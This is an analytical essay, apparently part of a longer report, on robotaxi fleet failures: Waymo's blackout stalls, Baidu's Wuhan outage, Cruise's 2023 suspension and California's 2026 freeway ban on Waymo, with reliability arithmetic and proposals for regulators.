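Much of the anger at the supervisors' hearing in March 2026 was about Waymo's reliance on people in the Philippines. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify this during a San Francisco emergency, and Jain answered that their location "had no implications" for the outage. Jain seems to be right about this. By Waymo's figures, a message to or from an overseas centre takes about a tenth of a second longer than one within the United States, which makes little difference when a car has been waiting for minutes.

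The critics have a stronger case on staffing numbers. Mahmood wanted Waymo to have more staff and to be able to call in many more during emergencies. Jain said the company already had systems that add assistants as demand rises, but those systems evidently did not keep up on 20 December. Cooper said Waymo had since improved its staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people it had added, KQED reported. The company also declined to tell supervisors its ratio of remote staff to cars or when its capacity would increase, according to the SFCTA.

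More assistants might not have shortened the dispatchers' calls unless some of them could answer the hotline. Waymo blamed the surge in requests from its cars for the slow hotline too, so the two services evidently drew on the same resource, most likely staff. An operator could avoid this by reserving some staff for emergency calls, but those staff would be idle most of the time.

### Cummings's lessons from military drones

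Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs George Mason University's robotics centre, studied the remote supervision of military drones before she turned to cars. She sees robotaxi companies repeating the military's early mistakes, and Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026) sets out her five lessons:

- **Delay.** Late information misleads the person who relies on it. A Waymo assistant told a car to turn left when the signal looked yellow on the video feed but had already turned red. Cummings wants assistants closer to the cars.
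- **Design.** Confusing controls caused many drone crashes. In one case the crew shut down the engine when they meant to fire a missile.
- **Workload.** Supervisors of many drones can be overwhelmed in a crisis and bored into inattention when nothing is happening.
- **Training.** The military revised its training once it understood what skills remote operators needed. When Cummings wrote, no regulations covered the qualifications of robotaxis' remote staff.
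- **Contingency planning.** A drone that loses contact can fly to a safe area or land by itself.

Workload and contingency planning explain the most about what happened to Waymo's service during the blackout. Waymo's remote assistants answer requests instead of watching cars, so boredom is probably less of a risk for them than it was for drone crews, but they face the same danger of overload.

The comparison with a drone's lost link is imperfect because, by Waymo's account, the cars' requests got through during the blackout but the remote assistants were slow to answer. Waymo told Markey that its cars bring themselves to safety if the connection to remote staff fails. A car waiting at a junction for a late answer is in much the same position, but it may not react in the same way. It would make sense to give cars a time limit, after which they treat silence as a lost connection and pull over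 if they can.

Some of the links between cars and assistants may also have failed. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks, which Waymo's filing does not list among the causes. If the networks fail completely, adding more assistants will not help.

Cummings argues that companies could have planned for the blackout because California loses power all the time. "This is not an edge case", she told Axios (*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). She wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup staff for a catastrophic failure, according to a Reuters analysis in the Cyprus Mail.

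### Koopman's demand for proof

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specializes in autonomous vehicle safety, saw the blackout as a warning about earthquakes. He told Reuters that regulators would be derelict if they did not now require some proof that robotaxi companies can handle one. He and Cummings both argue that fleets above a certain size should meet extra permit conditions because their failures can be larger. Koopman also suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials.

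Koopman called the blackout an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. He meant that Waymo had failed to manage a surge of cars that needed help at the same time. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues more generally that the safety of a robotaxi and its remote assistants should be judged together. At the hearing, Waymo cited an 88% reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers in San Francisco. Even if accurate, that figure measures how the cars drive and has little bearing on whether an ambulance can get past them when they stop.

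San Francisco asked the utilities regulator for something close to Koopman's proposal. The city wanted every operator to write an emergency plan that fits the size of its fleet, consult the city about it, share data on where cars had stopped and for how long, and test the plan in exercises, on the road if necessary. The city also observed that companies cooperate most readily while a permit decision is pending, which is an argument for making the plan a condition of the permit.

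Waymo disagreed that the regulator needed to act, saying the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that belonged in the rulemaking. It pointed to the changes it had already made, its incident managers on duty around the clock, and the more than 100 specialists it could call on. Waymo was describing its resources, but Koopman was asking for evidence that they work. Waymo could get some evidence by having several hundred simulated cars send help requests at once, measuring the longest wait, and repeating the test with half the assistants missing.

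### Asking fewer questions

Waymo's main remedy was to let staff mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests about dark signals. An internal alert now goes off when such requests suddenly increase. Allison Drutchas, a Waymo attorney, told a federal safety forum that the extra check had been counterproductive in the blackout. She said that in some areas and at some times, the car should rely on its own decision and proceed even if no assistant has replied.

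In the queue example, this remedy gets the most cars moving without hiring anyone or shrinking the fleet, and the alert shortens the detection delay. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, made a similar argument in defending Waymo's performance, telling the Chronicle that the cars could have avoided the jams without that layer of redundancy.

Removing a check adds risk, though. Waymo introduced these confirmations out of caution when its fleet was small, and in a blackout the cars must cross junctions among confused drivers and pedestrians. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but it is hard to tell how the software would do alone without knowing how many of them an assistant approved. The change also covers only one kind of request. After an earthquake, cars might request help with rubble, cracked roads or a police officer's hand signals, and a human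 check may be justified in those cases.

Waymo can also pause its service sooner, as it did in a smaller outage in July 2026. In December it had kept taking riders for almost an hour after the requests surged. An early pause takes cars off the road while the assistants still have time to help them, and it doesn't require Waymo to predict which requests the cars will send. But it also leaves people without rides, for an outage that may last only ten minutes. The July outage didn't test the new software much, because a fleet that has already left the streets sends few requests.

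## The March 2026 Apollo Go failure in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, in central China. Many were on fast roads, with passengers inside and traffic passing on both sides. The police blamed a "system failure", and Baidu has said almost nothing. By contrast, Waymo's trouble in San Francisco three months earlier began when traffic signals went dark, which overloaded its remote assistants.

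### Stranded on the ring roads

The traffic police hotline began receiving calls about stationary robotaxis at about 8:57 p.m., according to *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026). Caixin Global (2026) also gives 8:57 as the time of the first reports, but TechNode (2026) gives it as the time the cars stopped. The fault must have begun before the first calls, and outsiders can't work out the detection delay without knowing when.

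The police statement mentions only "multiple" vehicles. A traffic officer gave the figure of at least 100 in a video by the Shanghai news outlet The Paper, according to the Reuters report in The Standard, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. iFeng's later article *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) puts it at 80 to 100. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, so roughly one in ten stopped. It is unclear whether the others were parked, charging or still driving normally.

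Some cars stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police instead. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) relays the account of a passenger whose car turned a corner and stopped. The screen displayed instructions to stay inside with the seat belt fastened and a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, so the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached customer service within seconds, and got out.

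Others had much more trouble getting through. One passenger pressed the emergency button several times, but the system cut off each call, and the passenger had to call customer service more than 20 times, according to iFeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Another took half an hour to reach a representative, according to a post by the journalist Zeyi Yang that ForkLog (2026) quotes. The app still showed trips as running normally, according to Internet Info Agency (2026).

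Police and transport officials worked with Apollo Go staff to clear the roads and get people out. Some passengers waited nearly two hours. The police reported no injuries, and nobody seems to have disputed that. Infobae's *China prepara una reforma vial con reglas específicas para los vehículos autónomos* (2026) claims there were no accidents either, which is more doubtful. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions online videos of robotaxis being hit from behind, and iFeng's July article reports several rear-end collisions.

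As far as anyone outside Baidu knows, nobody ordered the cars to stop, so the decision delay didn't matter. The time was spent recovering the cars and their passengers. Apollo Go reportedly has remote drivers, who should have made recovery faster, but the failure may have been in the connection they rely on.

### What Baidu has not explained

The police called their finding preliminary and said they were still investigating. In FintecDaily's account, the customer service agent told the passenger that there was a network fault, which was about the closest the company came to an explanation. Apollo Go had not formally responded as of 3 April, according to Cheng (2026) in *System glitch halts Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan*.

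A city transport official had told reporters the day before that the authorities would publish their findings. As of late July, neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause, according to *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. By early September, Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily.

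The most common theory is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, so their software stopped them where they were. iFeng's July article presents this as fact without naming a source. Experts cited by Internet Info Agency thought a broken communication link was the likely cause. An industry insider in FintecDaily's article suspected that an automatic safety check had stopped the cars.

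A lost link would explain why so many cars stopped at about the same time, and perhaps why some calls for help failed. It doesn't explain as easily why only a tenth of the fleet stopped, unless most of the cars were off the road or used different servers. A bad software update sent to some of the cars could have looked much the same to people on the street. Baidu's records of when each car stopped and what its software did just before would probably show the cause.

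### Suspension, review and restart

On 1 April, Apollo Go's customer service confirmed that the company had suspended service throughout Wuhan. It is unclear whether Baidu chose to do this or officials told it to. The suspension included cars that had not stalled, which made sense because, until the cause was known, nobody could say which cars were safe.

Two weeks later, on 14 April, officials from the industry, public security and transport ministries met to launch a nationwide self-inspection campaign. They urged local authorities to assess their robotaxi programmes, supervise safety throughout testing and improve their emergency response, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

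Bloomberg reported on 29 April that China had also stopped issuing new robotaxi permits. Companies could not add driverless cars to their fleets, start new test projects or expand into new cities, according to The Star's version of the story, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and the ministries did not comment. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (The Standard, *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*).

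The permit halt took no running cars off the road. Pony AI and WeRide, two of Baidu's rivals, said their services in China were operating normally, but they could not expand either, although their cars had not failed in Wuhan. This is hard on the rivals but defensible. As long as regulators don't know why one company's cars stopped, they can't rule out the same weakness in another's, and holding fleets at their current size limits how many cars the next failure can strand. Regulators had also frozen approvals for several months from late 2024, after residents of Wuhan protested that robotaxis would put taxi drivers out of work.

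The industry-wide review ended in late June, and permitting resumed gradually in some cities, according to the Straits Times. One of the first permits went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. From early July, Wuhan residents posted videos of Apollo Go cars on the road, some with safety drivers inside. By 3 August, people could book rides again in three districts.

It took four months to restore part of the service after the fleet stopped in one evening. FintecDaily describes a cautious restart on simpler roads away from the busy centre. Passengers in one district completed trips, while those in another could place an order but waited a long time without any car accepting it.

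In August the national legislature began considering a revised road safety law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles. The manufacturer or importer would be responsible if a car broke a traffic rule while driving itself, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026). That could make a company responsible for a robotaxi stopped in a fast lane, but it wouldn't remove the car from the road.

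### Cruise's outages in 2022

WIRED reported in July 2022 that Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had lost contact with its entire fleet in San Francisco for about 20 minutes that May, during which staff couldn't see where the cars were or talk to the riders. In late June, nearly 60 cars stopped over about 90 minutes after losing contact with a company server.

If those reports are right, the Cruise outages are better evidence than Wuhan of the danger of depending on a server, because in Cruise's case the lost connection was reported from the start. The outages also show that this kind of failure was known well before Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in one city. Cruise's fleet was small in 2022, so a fault that disabled most of it stranded a few dozen cars, but the same fault in a fleet of 1,000 could strand hundreds.

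### How a shared cause hides in an average

A correlated failure can stay hidden for years in a fleet whose average record looks good. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, where each car has a 0.1% chance of stopping on a given day, one car stops per day on average. If the causes are independent, such as flat tyres or dirty sensors, ten or more cars would stop on the same day only about once in 25,000 years.

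Now suppose that a tenth of each car's risk comes from a cause that all the cars share, such as one server. Each car has a 0.09% daily chance of stopping for its own reasons, and the server has a 0.01% daily chance of failing and stopping them all. The average is still one stop a day:

(1,000 × 0.0009) + (1,000 × 0.0001) = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1

But a 0.01% daily chance means once in 10,000 days. About once in 27 years, all 1,000 cars stop together.

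An operator could easily miss this. After two years of service, there is a 93% chance that the server has never failed. The records would show about 0.9 stops a day, so the fleet would look slightly more reliable than the first one. Driving more miles on the same server wouldn't help much, because the server's failures depend on days of operation, not distance.

The operator's recovery plan might also be adequate for the usual one stop a day but not when all 1,000 cars stop at once. If the operator has ten crews and each takes half an hour to retrieve a car, the last car waits about 50 hours.

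Dividing the fleet among several servers makes failures smaller but more frequent. If ten servers each handle 100 cars and have the same daily risk of failure, one of the ten fails about every 2.7 years.

| Causes of stops | Average stops a day | Large failures |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1 | Ten or more cars on one day, about once in 25,000 years |
| A tenth of the risk from one shared server | 1 | All 1,000 cars, about once in 27 years |
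| A tenth of the risk from ten separate servers | 1 | 100 cars, about once in 2.7 years |

The total number of stops is the same, but ten crews could clear 100 cars in five hours. The operator would also be more likely to discover the weakness while it was still manageable. The benefit depends on the ten servers failing independently, which they won't if they all receive the same faulty update on the same night. Cars can also share a fault in their driving software, like the one behind Waymo's trouble on freeways in 2026.

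The Wuhan failure resembles the table's last row, since roughly a tenth of the fleet stopped, but the resemblance doesn't show that Baidu had divided its fleet this way.

### When the stop is the accident

Stopping a robotaxi on an elevated expressway can cause the crash it was meant to prevent, although stopping is often the cautious choice at a quiet junction. A driver travelling at 80 kilometres per hour needs roughly 70 metres to stop in good conditions. If a van ahead changes lanes at the last moment and reveals a stationary robotaxi 40 metres away, the driver can't stop in time.

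The passenger has no safe option either, because staying in the car risks a collision from behind and leaving it means crossing lanes of fast traffic on foot.

About 100 cars stopped, and the police reported no injuries. That is some evidence that drivers usually manage to avoid a stopped car with its hazard lights on, but 100 stops are too few to show that the risk is acceptably low. A 1% chance of seriously injuring someone at each stop would be far too high for something a company's software does on purpose, yet there would still be a 37% chance that 100 such stops caused no serious injuries.

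So the claim holds for fast roads but much less for slow streets. In the San Francisco blackout, the main harm came from robotaxis blocking ambulances, fire engines and buses. A single rule such as "stop where you are" can't suit both kinds of road, so a robotaxi's safe state should depend on where it is.

### Halting or driving on without contact

A car that halts whenever it loses contact with its server can be no more dependable than the server. Suppose the server works 99.99% of the time and fails for about 53 minutes a year. If those minutes come as 53 separate one-minute outages and the cars halt immediately, the whole fleet stops 53 times a year. If the cars wait two minutes before halting, none of these outages stops them. Waiting helps much less in a single 53-minute outage, because it only delays the stop by two minutes.

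If the connection is down for long, the server fault suspends the fleet without anyone deciding to. This is worse than an ordinary suspension because cars that halt when they lose contact stay in their lanes, and the operator can't tell them to move until the connection returns. When Waymo suspended its service in San Francisco, the cars that could still move took their riders to their destinations and drove back to base.

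A car that loses contact with its operator has good reasons to halt, though. The operator can't recall it, send it away from a fire or hear from a passenger who is ill, and the car can't get remote help with a situation it can't handle. The lost connection may also come from a cyber-attack or a bad update that has damaged the driving software too, in which case 1,000 cars shouldn't keep driving.

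Whether halting or driving on is more dangerous depends on why contact failed. Suppose 1,000 cars lose contact for an hour while their driving software is working well, and a car needs outside help once in every 500 hours of driving. If they all continue, about two cars will need help and not get it. If they all halt, 1,000 cars will be standing in the road. But if a bad update has left each car likely to make a serious mistake once an hour, driving on could produce about 1,000 serious mistakes. The car may be unable to tell which situation it is in.

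A sensible rule would let a car that loses its connection drive only as far as it must. The car could ignore a break of a few seconds, but after that refuse new trips, leave the fast lane and park at the first suitable place. At 60 kilometres per hour a car covers five kilometres in five minutes, so a five-minute limit would get most cars off an expressway. The fleet would be unsupervised for a few minutes rather than for the whole outage. Jamming the connection would also be less useful to an attacker, because it would neither freeze the cars in traffic nor let them keep driving all night.

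China's new safety standard for automated driving seems to take a similar approach. Under the draft, a car must respond reasonably using its own systems when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, according to iFeng's July article. Lexis China's *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026) reports that the industry ministry took comments on the draft until 24 June. The standard also requires a car to be at least as safe as a competent, attentive driver, and is due to take effect on 1 July 2027, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国拟修法 设自驾车道路交通安全制度*.

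A competent driver whose phone loses its signal doesn't stop in the fast lane, so a robotaxi that did would probably fail that test. Much will depend on what regulators accept as "reasonable", since a company could argue that stopping in lane is the most predictable thing a car can do. To check the assurances that companies gave Senator Markey about lost connections, regulators could disconnect many cars at once on a closed road. A trial with one car would miss part of the problem, because a lay-by with room for one robotaxi may not have room for ten.

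## California's orders against Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026

California's DMV has twice ordered a robotaxi operator to stop some or all of its driverless service. Waymo suspended its own service during the San Francisco blackout, and it is unclear who decided to suspend Apollo Go's in Wuhan. In October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, which took all of the company's driverless cars in the state off the road. In November 2026, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways and left the rest of the service running. The DMV acted against Cruise 22 days after one of its cars seriously injured a woman. It acted faster against Waymo, six days after three of its cars drove into roadworks, although no one was hurt.

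### Cruise's fleet cut, collision and suspension

On 17 August 2023 a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine in San Francisco. The next day the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated this and other incidents. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. At the time, the DMV could formally only suspend or revoke a permit, so any milder restriction needed the company's consent.

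On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. To reach a safe state, the software then pulled the car over, dragging her 20 feet, a distance given in The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*. Reducing the fleet had made a collision somewhat less likely, but it had not changed how the software responded to one, and any of the cars might have pulled over in the same way.

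Cruise met the DMV the next day and played video from the car. According to the DMV's suspension order of 24 October 2023, the footage ended when the car first stopped, Cruise did not disclose that the car then moved again, and the department learned this from another government agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly. The staff did not mention the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. The firm blamed bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that anyone had set out to deceive them. Cruise paid for the investigation, so that last finding calls for some caution, but the regulator was left uninformed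 whether or not the staff intended to deceive it.

The DMV received the complete footage on 13 October and suspended the permits 11 days later, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The regulator therefore lacked the most important evidence for half of the 22 days before the suspension. Two days after the order, Cruise paused its driverless service in other states too.

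In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay three penalties for incomplete disclosure: $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report to NHTSA. These penalties, about $2.1 million in total, were small compared with the loss of its permits. Cruise never resumed driverless rides in San Francisco, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

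The DMV suspended Cruise's permits, although the California State Assembly's 2026 paper on the new regulations describes them as "revoked". Suspension meant that Cruise could have the permits reinstated if it satisfied the department's conditions, which revocation would not have allowed.

### Restrictions short of a suspension

Since 28 April 2026 the DMV has been able to impose an operating restriction without the company's agreement, and different restrictions suit different faults. A smaller fleet would have helped in the December blackout, because fewer cars would have been waiting for the same remote assistants, but it does little to stop a car from driving between traffic cones. If the cars only go wrong on freeways, the DMV can take them off freeways. Limits on area or hours could keep them away from a stadium on match days, or from roads that crews repair at night. A human in each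 car could brake, but the company would lose the labour savings that robotaxis are supposed to bring.

To choose among them, the regulator has to know roughly where the fault lies. Restricting the types of road robotaxis could use would have been a poor response to the Wuhan failure, for example, because nobody outside Baidu could say whether the cause was related to the roads.

### The construction zones of spring 2026

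Waymo began freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Within six months its cars were driving into roadworks. The company described these incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the form manufacturers use to notify the agency of a safety defect.

In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again.

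Waymo gave two causes. Its software sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. A driver makes the second mistake by swerving around a slow lorry into a coned-off lane. Robotaxis also struggle with roadworks because they rely on detailed maps made beforehand, as Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) explains, and a crew can change the road overnight.

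In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade described one such ride in May. He saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and the car sped up. Police chased it before it left the highway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood. "We're going to die right here in the Waymo," he remembered telling his fiancée.

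News reports generally count two pauses in 2026, one in May and one in November. Waymo's form also describes a restriction in April, although it may have covered only part of the freeway service. That restriction matters because Waymo lifted it once it had put its first set of remedies in place, and the seven cars drove between the cones within a month of the committee's first meeting.

Waymo's Safety Board decided on 8 June to recall the 3,871 cars that could use freeways without a driver. For a robotaxi fleet, this kind of recall means a software update. Waymo owns all the cars and installed the update itself between 16 and 29 June.

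When Waymo first filed the form with NHTSA on 17 June, it promised only unspecified software improvements and "additional operational protocols". In the amended version of 2 July, Waymo specified that the software would recognize construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards, and slow the car down if it might be in one. The software would also respond better to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also gave its remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

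Sources disagree about when Waymo's cars returned to freeways. Waymo told NHTSA that it "began to resume freeway operations" on 25 June, four days before it finished updating the fleet. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return on 29 July, and other news outlets also date it to late July. Both dates could be right if Waymo used the first month for testing or employees' trips before carrying paying passengers. The pause lasted 37 days by Waymo's date and 71 days by Holt's.

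### Eleven more cars in closed lanes

The update did not solve the problem. Waymo cars were involved in eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to the summary of the company's later recall documents in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The count probably includes the three cars that entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November.

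On 6 November Waymo changed where its cars could operate so that they would encounter fewer freeway closures, Infobae reports. Three days later, three more cars drove through coned-off lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 incidents.

Of the 24 cars in the spring and autumn counts, at least 18 went wrong on four days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May, three on 5 November and three on 9 November. Correlated failures cluster like this when the shared cause is in the driving software. If one Waymo car misreads an arrangement of cones, the next will probably misread it too, whereas one human driver might make the mistake while the 20 behind see the cones and stay out.

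A fleet ought to have an advantage here, since its operator could use the first car's mistake to warn the others. If staff or software had noticed the first car among the cones near Burlingame, Waymo could have told the rest to avoid that stretch of road. Either nobody noticed in time or the cars arrived too close together for a warning to help.

### The encounter on Interstate 280

On 6 November a driverless Waymo car tried to get past a California Highway Patrol (CHP) traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, patrol cars slow or hold back all the traffic behind them, in this case so that someone could clear debris from the road.

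Several accounts support the claim that police had to block the car. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. Rivers writes that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked that too. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) attributes to the CHP a statement that several officers had to use their cruisers and that the agency had no communication with Waymo about the incident. The blocking seems well established, but the lack of contact is less certain because it rests on Freedom Bunker alone, a weaker source than the others.

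It would be understandable if the CHP didn't contact Waymo, because California's emergency line and the voice device on the car both suit a vehicle that is already stopped. An officer can't talk through the window of a car going 65 miles per hour, and the car would travel more than half a mile in the 30 seconds the operator has to answer a call. So the officers stopped it with their own vehicles. They didn't need the operator's cooperation, but they had to drive into the path of a car that wasn't responding to them.

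The June software update might not have helped even if it had worked perfectly. Its improved response to emergency vehicles applied when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, and a traffic break to clear debris is not one. Engineers who write a fix after an incident often cover only the circumstances of that incident, in this case police cars in construction zones.

### From the incidents to the order

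On 11 November, the DMV restricted Waymo's permits for testing and regular service with immediate effect. The order bars the company from operating driverless cars on any California freeway, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered places where people were working. He said the I-280 encounter had also contributed.

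The public did not learn of the order until 17 November, when the San Francisco Business Times reported it. By the end of that day, Waymo had also taken its driverless cars off freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

| Interval | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident to the DMV's order | 22 days | 6 days from Route 101, 5 from I-280 |
| Order to taking effect | Same day | Same day |
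| Order to public knowledge | Same day | 6 days |
| Order to the operator's pause in other states | 2 days | 6 days or less |

The table counts the days to the order against Waymo from 5 November, which makes the DMV look slightly faster. If the first autumn incident happened on 1 October, the order came 41 days after it. The DMV may not have known about the autumn incidents before 5 November, and its public explanation mentions only the incidents in May and on 5 and 6 November.

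Nearly all of the time went to noticing the problem and deciding how to respond. Once the DMV had decided, the halting delay was less than a day, because an operator can change where its whole fleet drives by sending an instruction. Three cars entered closed lanes on 9 November, during the days spent deciding. If they were in California, an order on the evening of the 6th would have kept them off the freeway.

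### Are regulators readier to use a smaller stop?

A regulator whose only formal tool is to shut a company down may hesitate over a worrying fault that has not yet hurt anyone. The two orders fit this idea well. The DMV suspended Cruise only after a severe injury and a dispute over evidence. It restricted Waymo after incidents with no reported collisions, and it seems very unlikely that it would have ended all of Waymo's rides in the state over them.

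Philip Koopman, the vehicle safety specialist who had called for proof that Waymo could handle an earthquake, approved of the order. He told the New York Times that it was "more of a firm hand than we've seen before", as quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). He must have meant the DMV's past treatment of Waymo, since the DMV was considerably firmer with Cruise.

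But two orders can't settle the question, and some of the evidence points the other way. The DMV had held its new powers for three weeks when seven cars drove between the cones on 18 May. Groveman later mentioned "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after those incidents, which could mean the department imposed a restriction. But Waymo's recall form attributes the pause to the company's own committee, and news reports describe it as voluntary. If Waymo's version is complete, the DMV had a measure that fitted the problem exactly but didn't use it, and left the company to act on its own.

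Another, simpler explanation for the speed in November is that the same fault had come back after Waymo reported it fixed, and a video of police struggling to hold back a robotaxi had drawn millions of views. Even without graded powers, the regulator might have acted quickly, perhaps by asking Waymo to leave the freeways voluntarily. It had made a similar request in 2023, when it asked Cruise to halve its fleet and Cruise agreed within a day.

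The new powers probably made the most difference after the order. Cruise could have withdrawn its consent to the fleet cut at any time, at the risk of its permit, whereas Waymo cannot return to California's freeways until the DMV agrees. A regulator with graded measures might also choose a mild restriction when the evidence warrants a suspension, but there is no sign of this in either case.

### Past the state line

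The software that drove into closed lanes in California was also driving cars in Arizona, Florida and Texas. The DMV's authority ends at the state line, as Potter points out, so its order alone did not protect road workers in Phoenix. Waymo chose to extend the stop to its other freeway markets "to evaluate our performance", according to its statement in KPBS's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Cruise did much the same in 2023.

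Both companies had strong reasons to do so. After one state has declared a service an imminent hazard, a crash involving the same software in another state would be very hard to defend in court or to the public. A company with less to lose, or one convinced that the first regulator was wrong, might keep its cars running in other states. It could argue that they behave differently there because the roads and signs are different.

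Other states can issue their own orders, but they first need to know about the problem. The order against Waymo was not public for six days. Unless the DMV or Waymo told them privately, officials in Arizona, Florida and Texas had no way to know that California had found an imminent hazard in a service running on their own freeways. Publishing such an order on the day it takes effect would require almost no effort.

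The federal government can act in all the states at once, usually through a recall. Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One covers the closed freeway lanes, and the other covers police officers directing traffic by hand. The second follows a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished the update for the second recall on 6 November, the day of the I-280 encounter. Rivers puts the number of recalled cars at 4,488, which seems to be the entire fleet.

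The closed-lane recall has no permanent fix yet, so the interim remedy is to stop the cars from using freeways. This makes the nationwide pause somewhat less voluntary, because Waymo has told NHTSA that its cars have a safety defect on freeways and would struggle to return them there in any state without showing the agency a remedy. But Waymo started the recall process itself. A state order therefore reaches other states only if the operator extends it, or if the federal regulator or the other states also act.

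### What would count as evidence for a restart

The DMV will lift the restriction when Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action. CBS News reports that Waymo must provide evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations, and that the department will then review it. The DMV does not appear to have published a standard that the evidence must meet. As of 30 November, the cars were still off the freeways and Waymo was still working on the software.

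Meanwhile, Waymo is testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) suggests that it may do this outside California, but the order, as reported, covers only driverless cars, so it should allow supervised tests in the state too.

Almost all of the evidence will come from Waymo. Cruise's meeting with the DMV is the obvious warning about relying on a company's evidence, but a company can also mislead a regulator by being honestly mistaken about its own fix. Waymo reported in July that its software had a remedy for construction zones, and nothing suggests it was being dishonest.

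The same thing may have happened with school buses. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because they had passed stopped buses with flashing red lights. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the violations it is looking into happened after Waymo said it had installed the update, according to The Straits Times.

A period without incidents is also weak evidence that a fix worked. If Waymo's cars entered no closed lanes between late July and 1 October, when its autumn count begins, a regulator reviewing the fix at the end of September would have seen about two months without any incidents and could reasonably have concluded that it worked. Waymo extended freeway service to Austin that September, and there were eleven incidents in the 40 days from 1 October.

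Some arithmetic shows how much testing the DMV might need. Suppose that the new software still enters one closure in every 1,000 that it meets. The chance that it gets through *n* closures without a mistake is:

0.999ⁿ

For 300 closures this is 74%, so a defective system would probably pass. It takes about 3,000 closures to bring the chance down to 5%. Even that assumes each closure is a separate test, which the clusters suggest is wrong. If 3,000 cars pass the same set of cones, they show only how the software handles that set. The DMV should therefore count different closures rather than miles or cars, and include awkward ones, with missing cones, poor lighting or a patrol car parked at an angle. When Waymo changes the software substantially, some of the old evidence no longer applies.

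Outsiders supplied some of the most important facts. Another government agency told the DMV about the dragging, and a video on social media showed the public what happened on I-280. California could use such sources more. Its transport department, Caltrans, manages the freeways and knows where closures are planned. If the DMV obtained the cars' location records for those stretches, it could count the incursions itself instead of waiting for Waymo to report them. The records would still come from Waymo, but the company would take a greater risk by omitting a car from a complete log than by not mentioning an awkward detail in a meeting.

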